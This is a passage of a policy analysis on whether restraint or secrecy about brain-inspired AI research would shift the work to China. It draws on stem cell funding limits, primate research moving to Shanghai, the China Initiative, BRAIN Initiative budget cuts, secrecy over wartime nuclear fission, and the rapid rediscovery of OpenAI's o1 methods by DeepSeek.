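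Zeng's group is the best placed of the four because it already studies plasticity and has the software to test new rules. It would still need biological data, which could come from the institutes in Shanghai and Wuhan or from Western laboratories that continued to publish. A joint effort is plausible, especially if Western scientists who had lost their grants joined. It would probably take years to match an established Western program, and it would compete with other projects Beijing wants for the same people. If Li's team switched to work on the cortex, for example, it would have less time for language models.

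Chinese groups could do much more with an algorithm that someone else had found. They can train a model with 76 billion parameters on Chinese chips, simulate spiking networks with billions of neurons, and build new hardware if the algorithm needs it. SpikingBrain included gated linear attention within about two years of that method's first appearance. A published account of how the cortex learns would interest far more people than gated linear attention did, and Chinese engineers would probably have a version running much sooner.

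## Where the work went when stem cell, primate and brain research lost support

When other fields lost support, some scientists moved abroad, while others found new money at home, changed subject or did less research. Their choices give some idea of whether cortex researchers would take their work to China.

### Embryonic stem cells and the American limits of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, using a method that destroys the embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund research on any line. The federal limits lasted until March 2009.

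Bush's policy brought the first federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, since the Clinton administration had invited proposals but never awarded a grant. American scientists lost only money they had expected, as most had hoped for much more. Few had foreseen the policy's details, so laboratories could not have adjusted to it in advance, which makes it useful to economists.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting citations to 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a government report of June 2001. They counted the citing papers by American and foreign authors separately, up to 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also took off around 1998 with Americans in the lead, but the Bush policy did not affect it. If the American share of follow-on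 work fell only for stem cells, the general spread of science to other countries could not be the reason.

Compared with foreign work, American follow-on work was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the gap was 29 percent. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, although it was still estimated at 21 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the American figure was already low in 1999, before the 2000 presidential election.

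These percentages don't show whether any work moved. Suppose American and foreign scientists each produce 100 papers, and then the American total falls to 41 while the foreign total stays the same. American output is now 59 percent below foreign output, but no work has moved abroad. If the American total instead falls to 58 and the foreign total rises to 142, the gap is the same, but foreign scientists have made up for all 42 papers the Americans stopped producing.

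The statistical model estimates foreign work separately, using RNA interference research as the comparison. Foreign work was 7 percent above the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 28 percent above it from 2004 to 2007. These estimates imply displacement rates of about 13 percent and more than 300 percent, but their margins of error are very wide. In the earlier period, foreign work could have been anywhere from 43 percent below the expected level to double it. The study is good evidence that American work fell behind and then largely caught up, but its estimates are too imprecise to establish the displacement rate.

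### Which countries gained

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of research on other stem cells and on RNA interference.

| Country | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
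|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| South Korea | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The American share was no lower than in the other two fields, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the limits had no significant overall effect after a brief early lag. This conflicts less with the citation study than it seems to. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so even a steep early drop would hardly show in a total for the whole period. Vakili's team also credited each paper to every country where it had an author. Almost 30 percent of the American papers had foreign co-authors, so some laboratory work may have moved to partners abroad without lowering the American share.

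Surprisingly, China's share of embryonic stem cell papers was only about half its share of the comparison fields. Its rules were permissive, and people working on regenerative medicine there told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference. Britain, Israel, South Korea and Singapore all did better than expected. If work left the United States, China doesn't seem to have been the main beneficiary, though its research system was much weaker then than it is now.

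Germany and Japan restricted the research itself, not just the funding. Together with eight other countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, they produced 11 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 25 to 28 percent of those in the comparison fields. Laws appear to have held research back for longer than the American funding limits did. However, some of the gains in other countries' shares are arithmetic, because when German scientists publish less, Singapore's share rises even if Singapore publishes no more.

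There is better evidence of displacement in derivation, the making of new cell lines, which the limits mainly targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did about 6 percent less in derivation than in the field overall. From 2002 to 2005, countries with permissive rules had a share of derivation research almost 18 percent higher than their share of the whole field. Derivation accounted for less than a tenth of the papers, so the shift hardly affected the totals. Similarly, counts of neuroscience papers could stay level while the few projects that worry Byrnes moved to other countries.

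### How much stayed at home with other funders

Much of the American recovery came from scientists who found other funding. Furman and colleagues estimate that follow-on work fell by about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities and 46 percent at other institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but the others recovered less. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its professors ran a second laboratory to avoid using federally funded equipment on cells that were ineligible for federal funding.

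States later provided more money. In 2004, California voters passed Proposition 71, which set up a state stem cell agency, and by 2006 Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey were also funding the research. States provided $250 million in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the National Institutes of Health spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal year 2008. California ended up with 30 percent of American papers. Output rose in the states that funded the work early and fell in those that never did.

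State money can't explain how the recovery began, though. American output started to pick up in 2004, but New Jersey didn't award the first state research grants until December 2005. Furman and colleagues note that even in 2007, scientists had received grants worth only a small part of what states had approved. Private donors and foreign partners probably mattered more at first. The number of papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists fell in 2001, but the limits had no measurable effect on it after that.

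An opinion article, The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argued that the limits had increased total funding by mobilizing states, industry and philanthropy. That may be right, but some work was still cut back without moving elsewhere. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, the neuroscientist Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work on embryonic cells because it took time and resources from other things.

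Money from a donor in Boston or an agency in California keeps work in the West, so it reduces how much the West gives up and does not count as displacement. Suppose the federal government stops funding 40 projects, American donors and states take over funding for 20 of them, and China adds 5. The West has given up 20 projects, displacement is 25 percent, and the world has 15 fewer projects. Counting only the federal cut and the Chinese response would give a loss of 35.

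Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding limit most often when their field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the limit. Private investors are much keener on brain-inspired AI than they were on stem cells. In one round, the startup Flourish raised twice what all the states provided for stem cells in 2007. A limit on federal grants alone would therefore probably move much brain research into companies, where safety researchers would be less likely to see it. Whether neuroscientists would disagree with the reason for the limit is harder to predict. Most stem cell researchers thought their work would save lives and saw no harm in it, but a neuroscientist persuaded by Byrnes would not look for another sponsor.

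### Primate research and the move to Shanghai

Monkey research is closer to what Byrnes worries about, because a monkey's cortex resembles a human's and scientists can record from its neurons while the animal learns. European Union law allows such experiments only when no other species would do, and public opposition can be fierce.

Nikos Logothetis has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, since 1996. After footage from his laboratory showed monkeys in distress, about 800 people gathered outside to demand an end to the work, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*. He and his family received death threats, and he faced charges, later dismissed, of breaking animal-welfare laws. In 2015 he announced that he would switch from primates to rodents. The authorities had found no serious violations,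 according to *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research.

In 2020 Logothetis said his laboratory would move to China. By January 2021 he and Pu Muming were co-directing a new International Center for Primate Brain Research in Shanghai. Its main goal was to understand how the brain organizes itself, from single neurons to whole systems, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021). He was still its director five years later, when the academy gave him an award for international cooperation, as it reported in *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026).

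This is a real case of displacement. Work that a leading scientist had given up in Germany resumed in China, with a new building and the backing of one of China's most influential neuroscientists. Another job advertisement from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021) noted that the center's parent organization also does brain-inspired computing, so results about the cortex would easily reach researchers in that field. But the department Logothetis set up there studies conscious perception, not the cortex's learning algorithm. For Byrnes's purposes, China's gain was skill in recording from a living primate brain.

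He restarted primate research in Shanghai at least five years after giving it up. A safety researcher who wanted more time might count that delay as a partial success.

The careers of two scientists with ties to both Europe and China don't show that European primate research has moved to China. Henry Evrard's profile on Loop, a directory of researchers, gives the Shanghai center as his main post but also lists a center at the University of Tübingen. Leopoldina's *Prof. Dr. Nikos K. Logothetis*, a profile by Germany's national academy of sciences, gives no end date for Logothetis's Max Planck post. Showing a general move would require counting the European laboratories that closed or shrank, tracking where their staff went, and comparing the results with another group, such as rodent laboratories in the same countries.

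China also had its own reasons to expand primate research. In 2014 William Newsome, who helped lead the planning of the American BRAIN Initiative, urged Chinese neuroscientists to develop work on primates, according to NYU Shanghai, because monkeys have the well-developed prefrontal cortex needed for studying higher thought. Pu's colleagues were cloning genetically modified monkeys by 2018. Most of what Chinese primate centers do today would probably be happening even without the protests in Tübingen.

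Whether scientists would move also depends on why they stopped. Moving to Shanghai freed Logothetis from the people who objected to his experiments. Moving would not help a scientist who held back for fear of what the discovery might lead to, because the algorithm would be just as dangerous if found in China. Scientists forced to stop by a funder would have much more reason to go.

### The China Initiative

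The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter national security threats from China. Its investigations of university scientists made many others afraid to work with Chinese colleagues. The initiative therefore offers some evidence about restraint on collaboration, although it restricted ties between people rather than a subject of research.

The clearest evidence comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), which reports that a majority of American scientists of Chinese origin felt the chilling effect of fear. Some considered leaving the country, especially junior faculty and people with federal grants. Others considered avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science. Leaving could move work to China, while avoiding federal grants could move it to private funders in the United States. But many people who think about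 leaving never do, so the survey answers can't be used to calculate how much work moved.

Actual departures are hard to attribute to the initiative. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) cites earlier research that found departures of scientists of Chinese descent gaining momentum from 2010, eight years before the initiative began. Departures are also common in general, as the title of *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) indicates. Only departures above the normal rate would count as an effect of American policy.

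The 2024 study looked at 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had started after 2018, which the study treats as a sign that tensions had damaged the older half of the group. That conclusion is doubtful because the study also found that the group had grown by around 10 percent a year since 2000, and a group growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years. About half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had been driven out. The figures are at least as consistent with the United States still attracting these scientists as with it losing them.

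A better comparison is between American scientists who worked with Chinese colleagues and those who worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, because the pandemic disrupted all international research during the same years. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) makes this comparison and focuses on scientists who respond to the tensions by changing direction. A scientist who drops a joint project with a Chinese partner and takes up a new subject at home does not directly move the work to China, although the partner may continue it alone.

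*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) traced scientific ties among the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan over several decades, and found that those between the United States and China strengthened and then weakened. It mentions the China Initiative as a commonly cited reason, but the trend alone can't show how much of the decline was due to the initiative rather than to trade disputes, visa rules or China's own policies.

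The effect could be larger or smaller for brain-inspired AI. A limit on funding for cortex research that applied to everybody would give Chinese-born scientists no special reason to leave. A ban on working with Chinese laboratories might give them one if it made them feel like suspects. China already recruits people in this field, so such a ban could send it the expertise that Western governments were trying to withhold.

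### The BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative comes closest to a direct test, because much research on the cortex depends on its tools and maps. Its money has come from the regular budgets of ten institutes and centers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set the extra amounts for each year in advance. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to 2025. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) puts the 2026 total at $429 million.

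| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The total fell by 53 percent in two years and then recovered part of the loss. When Cures Act money jumped in 2023, Congress halved the regular budget, and it didn't restore the cut when the Cures Act money fell back on schedule. No one set out to slow brain research. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also traces the 2025 reduction to the level set in the Cures Act. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* reported a 33 percent increase for 2026, which came almost entirely from a scheduled rise in Cures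 Act money.

The next drop could be larger. Cures Act funding ended with the 2026 fiscal year, on September 30. If the regular budget stays the same, the BRAIN Initiative will have about $234 million, roughly a third of its 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million to fill the gap. The House bill for 2027 contains no Cures Act money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In June, COSSA, an association that represents social scientists, expected the year to begin under a temporary funding measure, with the details still undecided (*FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026).

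No shift abroad is visible yet. Published accounts of the cuts describe delayed and smaller programs, not laboratories leaving for China. This is weak evidence, because the accounts are mostly about budgets and researchers have had little time to move. Grants usually last several years, so a laboratory that won one in 2023 may only now be running out of money. The BRAIN Initiative is also still making awards. On August 31, 2026, it invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for about $1 million a year to study brain circuits, though it gave them only 38 days, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

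Even if neuroscientists did start leaving, it would be hard to attribute this to the BRAIN cuts, because other funding changes affected scientists throughout the NIH. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) describes terminated grants, a pause in foreign collaborations and a switch to paying for several years of a grant at once, which leaves money for fewer new ones. A study could help separate the causes by following people whose BRAIN grants ended and comparing them with neuroscientists who had other NIH grants. If more of the first group moved to China, or their Chinese competitors grew faster, the BRAIN cuts would be a plausible reason.

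Scientists who lose BRAIN grants can also apply to other parts of NIH that fund neuroscience. The initiative accounts for less than 1 percent of the agency's $47.2 billion budget. Private money may be less of a substitute in medicine than it is in AI. The head of the American Brain Foundation, which relies on philanthropy, argued in MS NOW's *Drastic cuts to NIH will halt brain research* that private efforts depend on federally funded science, and warned that scientists who leave the laboratory for clinical work rarely return. She was campaigning against cuts, but her point about careers is plausible, and research lost that way wouldn't go to China either.

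The BRAIN cuts also differ from the restraint Byrnes has in mind because they reduce support for connectomics and studies of the brain's reward systems, which he wants more of, as well as for research on the cortex. They also give Beijing no reason to think that Washington considers the cortex dangerous or strategically important. A deliberate limit would come with an explanation, which Chinese officials might take as a warning or as a tip about where to invest. Flourish has raised more than the initiative's 2026 budget. Its investors will presumably spread that money over several years, but American research on the brain's "core algorithm" could still be growing while the public program shrinks. If so, China would have little missing work to replace.

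## What withholding results achieved in nuclear fission and language models

Byrnes's own form of restraint is to say as little as he can about how the cortex might learn, which doesn't take funding away from anyone. Withholding a result slows a rival only if the rival doesn't find it independently, steal it, or guess from the silence that there is something to find. Physicists faced all three problems when they tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret around the start of the Second World War. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, faced some of them in 2024 when it withheld details of a new way of training language models.

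### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable. The historian Weart (1976) notes in *Scientists with a secret* that the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would indeed not have worked.

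News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it more prudent to assume that one would occur.

On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The surviving correspondence shows a weaker request. Szilard wrote that some American physicists were discussing a halt to publication but had reached no conclusion, and that he might cable later. Fermi also wrote to Paris that week and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris group published its finding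 that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay printing. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

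Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. Szilard explained that those neutrons were a different, harmless kind, released seconds after the split, and that the group that had found them would cooperate. Joliot-Curie still decided to publish. According to Weart, the French doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, had been proposed by two refugees with little standing. They also feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money for research on nuclear power.

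On April 19, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but it would have to cover every laboratory able to take up the question. Only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were working on it at the time of the first neutron experiments. The attempt at secrecy failed even though so few people had to agree.

The next French paper, on April 22, estimated that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason. *Leo Szilard*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), likewise attributes the collapse of self-censorship largely to Joliot-Curie's refusal.

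### The American system of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States continued. In April 1940 Szilard drafted a new letter to Joliot-Curie that mentioned reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and studying it in secret. He took these reports as a reason to delay American papers too.

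By then Szilard had withheld his own calculations for a reactor. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and agreed only when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him.

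In June two Berkeley physicists published their observation of the first step toward plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, proposing that authors voluntarily submit papers on fission to his committee, which would approve harmless ones and circulate sensitive ones to a few people. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government participation. The Berkeley researchers who discovered plutonium in December 1940 also cooperated. They sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

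Breit succeeded partly because France was falling to the German army, which changed many scientists' minds. Intervening was also easy because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. Neuroscientists publish in hundreds of journals, and many post their papers online before any editor has read them. A similar committee today would need the laboratories' cooperation.

### Whether the graphite secret cost Germany a reactor

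A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main choices were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable. Germany chose heavy water and never got enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's measurement could have changed the Germans' approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German program, later also blamed Bothe's result.

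Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They rechecked both countries' measurements, which used the same formula:

*absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)*

Here *N* is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and *L* is the distance that neutrons spread through the graphite before it absorbs them. Scattering is the tendency of neutrons to bounce off carbon. Bothe and Fermi both used a scattering value nearly a fifth too low, so they overestimated absorption. The table gives the original and corrected figures in millibarns, a unit of the effective target area that an atom presents to a neutron. The last column expresses all the impurities together as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons.

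| Graphite | Absorption, original | Absorption, corrected | Boron equivalent, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX (United States) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer (United States) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT (United States) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon would have a neutron absorption cross-section of 3.2 millibarns. A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8 millibarns, so the Siemens graphite was barely under the limit even after the correction.

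Bothe did overestimate how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons. He burned a sample, measured how much the ash absorbed, and attributed the rest of the absorption to the carbon. But much of the boron had escaped as gas during the burning. Fermi had tried the same test two weeks earlier and couldn't explain his missing boron. Szilard guessed that it had evaporated. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, worked out something similar and reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941.

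The German army therefore knew about the boron when it reviewed the program in February 1942. It rejected graphite anyway because it thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. American manufacturers made it with unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime priority. Siemens had used American coke too, but its imports stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi made his measurement.

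On this evidence, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's paper that pure carbon works, as Heisenberg had predicted in 1939, but not how to get enough of it. Germany also had little interest in building a bomb. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker concluded that officials and scientists didn't expect one in time for the war. Gottstein attributes the end of the project to its cost and length.

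Park and colleagues make a strong case about 1942, when Germany was short of coke even for steel. It is harder to know what German physicists would have tried if they had read Fermi's result in the summer of 1940. They might have looked harder for clean material, but they would still have been unlikely to find it, so secrecy probably kept from Germany a fact that it couldn't have used.

### What the silence told Soviet physicists

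The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wanted his country to resume the nuclear research that the German invasion had interrupted, but he couldn't convince his colleagues. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books, thought it unclear whether the letter made a difference by itself.

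Moscow already had much better evidence. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says a British report reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, about three months after it was completed. The report concluded that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Nobody acted on it, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap and the German army was approaching Moscow. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 after learning of some German work.

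The project stayed small for the rest of the war. In May 1945 Beria and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only 400 more people. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) also reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency, although they knew a lot about the American program. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a bomb as quickly as possible. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program, many of them mining uranium.

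The lack of American papers on fission alerted Flerov, but it seems to have had little effect on what the Soviet state did. The bombing of Hiroshima had a far greater effect because it proved that the bomb worked, whereas Beria could dismiss a stolen report as a trick.

Published work also helped Soviet physicists directly. In 1939 Peierls published a method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used his paper to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms, close to the figure in the secret British report. Withholding the paper might have delayed their result, though perhaps not for long, since they were already working on chain reactions.

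After the war, former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. In late 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. But knowing how the bomb worked was not enough to build one. The Soviet Union had spies, excellent physicists and almost unlimited political support, and it still took until 1949 to build a bomb, partly because it first had to find uranium.

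### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from rewards. It also published charts showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

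The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, it released the full version, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the training method. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's December version of o1.

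The central part of the recipe is short. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program checks each one. The training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose a model writes four answers, and only one is correct. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, which gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. In DeepSeek's first experiment, this raised the model's score on the competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then used several thousand examples and further rounds of training to make the reasoning more readable.

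DeepSeek had to discover for itself that such simple rewards were enough. It also tried grading every step of the reasoning, and searching through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves, but neither worked well enough at large scale. It described these failures in its paper, so other laboratories did not have to repeat them.

DeepSeek learned from o1 that long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was worth a large investment. Its paper credits o1 as the first to get better results by lengthening the reasoning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach the same week R1 was released.

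The four months between the two releases are an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery takes, because both companies had begun relevant work before the first release. DeepSeek had published its formula for comparing answers in February 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, and later linked it to the work that became o1. If OpenAI had the main idea by then, it was at least 14 months ahead of R1, and most of that time passed before o1-preview was public. OpenAI may therefore have gained more time by staying silent before it released o1-preview than by staying silent afterward.

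### The dispute over copied outputs

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied distilling them deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained text written by OpenAI's models.

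The public evidence doesn't show how much copying OpenAI's models helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have gotten good answers from them, but OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning. The large gain in the first experiment came from checking answers automatically, and other groups soon improved other models with similar methods. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though it may have improved the model that DeepSeek started from.

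In DeepSeek's own tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent on the same competition, while a model of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47 percent. Selling access to a model therefore gives rivals useful training data, even if the seller never explains how it trained the model. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale.

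### How far open and Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights were on average about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so the estimates probably differ in large part because of their methods and the periods they cover.

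These lags reflect access to chips, money and data as well as ideas, and distillation may have shortened them, so they don't measure what secrecy achieves. They are also lags between released models, so a company that keeps its best model private for six months is further ahead than the figures suggest. Still, they make it hard to believe that American companies' secrecy about training methods has kept Chinese companies years behind.

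### A secret algorithm for learning

The cortex's learning algorithm would be harder to protect than the bomb was. If it is as compact as Byrnes believes, somebody could explain it in a short paper or a conversation. Nobody would need uranium or pure graphite to use it, and he estimates that a gaming card would be enough. In the fission case, shortages of material gave protection that secrecy alone could not. An algorithm might have no such protection, so a single leak could end the delay.

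A working system would also show rivals that somebody had made a computer learn from little data, which people already know brains can do. Rivals could then justify spending much more on the search for the method. How much else they learned would depend on what the developers revealed. OpenAI told competitors roughly where to look by naming reinforcement learning. If a company unveiled an unusually quick learner without mentioning the cortex, competitors would have more possibilities to test, unless they already knew that it employed neuroscientists to look for the brain's algorithm, as Flourish does.

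An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a Western laboratory finds the algorithm and keeps it secret. China has a 2 percent chance each year of finding it independently, as in the earlier example. The chance doubles to 4 percent if Western silence makes China suspicious, and rises to 50 percent if the laboratory demonstrates a working system. The second column of figures adds a 20 percent chance each year that the secret leaks.

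| What China notices | Mean lead with no leaks | Mean lead with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 years | 4.6 years |
| The silence | 25 years | 4.3 years |
| A working system | 2 years | 1.7 years |

A laboratory that can prevent leaks should worry a good deal about alarming China with a conspicuous silence. If leaks are likely, alarming China shortens the lead by only a few months, because China would probably have got the algorithm soon anyway. A demonstration shortens the lead greatly whether or not leaks are likely. The 50 percent figure is a guess, but R1 suggests that it could be too low when a rival is already close.

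A company whose investors expect products can't avoid demonstrations for long. A publicly funded laboratory or a foundation could wait, so withholding is more plausible for them than for a startup. Partial results would also be easier to withhold. A finding about one step in cortical learning might not make a machine do anything impressive, so there would be no product to announce, and rivals would still have to find that step themselves. Fermi's carbon measurement and Turner's prediction were partial results of this kind.

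Withholding results gains more time when few rivals can repeat the work. Recording from a living cortex and building a theory from the results take skills that most AI companies lack, and Chinese groups may still depend on Western theory more than co-authorship figures suggest. DeepSeek, by contrast, already had nearly everything it needed. If several laboratories are about to find the same thing, one laboratory gains little by withholding its results unless the others do too, as Joliot-Curie told Szilard.

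The silence should also be hard to notice. Flerov could see that a whole subject had disappeared from American journals. Neuroscientists publish so much that a few missing papers on cortical learning would be easy to overlook, especially if their authors kept publishing on other subjects. A formal ban on the topic would draw much more attention. But researchers who quietly hold back their best work need some reward. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, and Breit offered authors the original date on their papers.

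Distillation may threaten an algorithm less than it threatened o1. A rival that trains on a model's answers copies some of the model's knowledge but not its learning algorithm. If a brain-like system is valuable mainly because it learns new things quickly, a copy trained on its answers would lack the most important part. The developers would still have to keep the code secret, and a single employee could leak it.

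## What cross-border moratoria achieved in gene splicing, embryo editing and mirror life

Joliot-Curie would have accepted a pact on fission only if it covered every laboratory able to do the work. Biologists have come closer to such pacts than physicists did. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a worldwide pause on some gene-splicing experiments. In 2015 an international committee declared it irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos, and in 2024 scientists in nine countries warned against building mirror-image bacteria. The three efforts differed in how many groups could do the work, how clearly the forbidden act was defined, what commercial or military value people gave up, how anyone could detect a violation, and what part China played.

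### The pause on gene splicing

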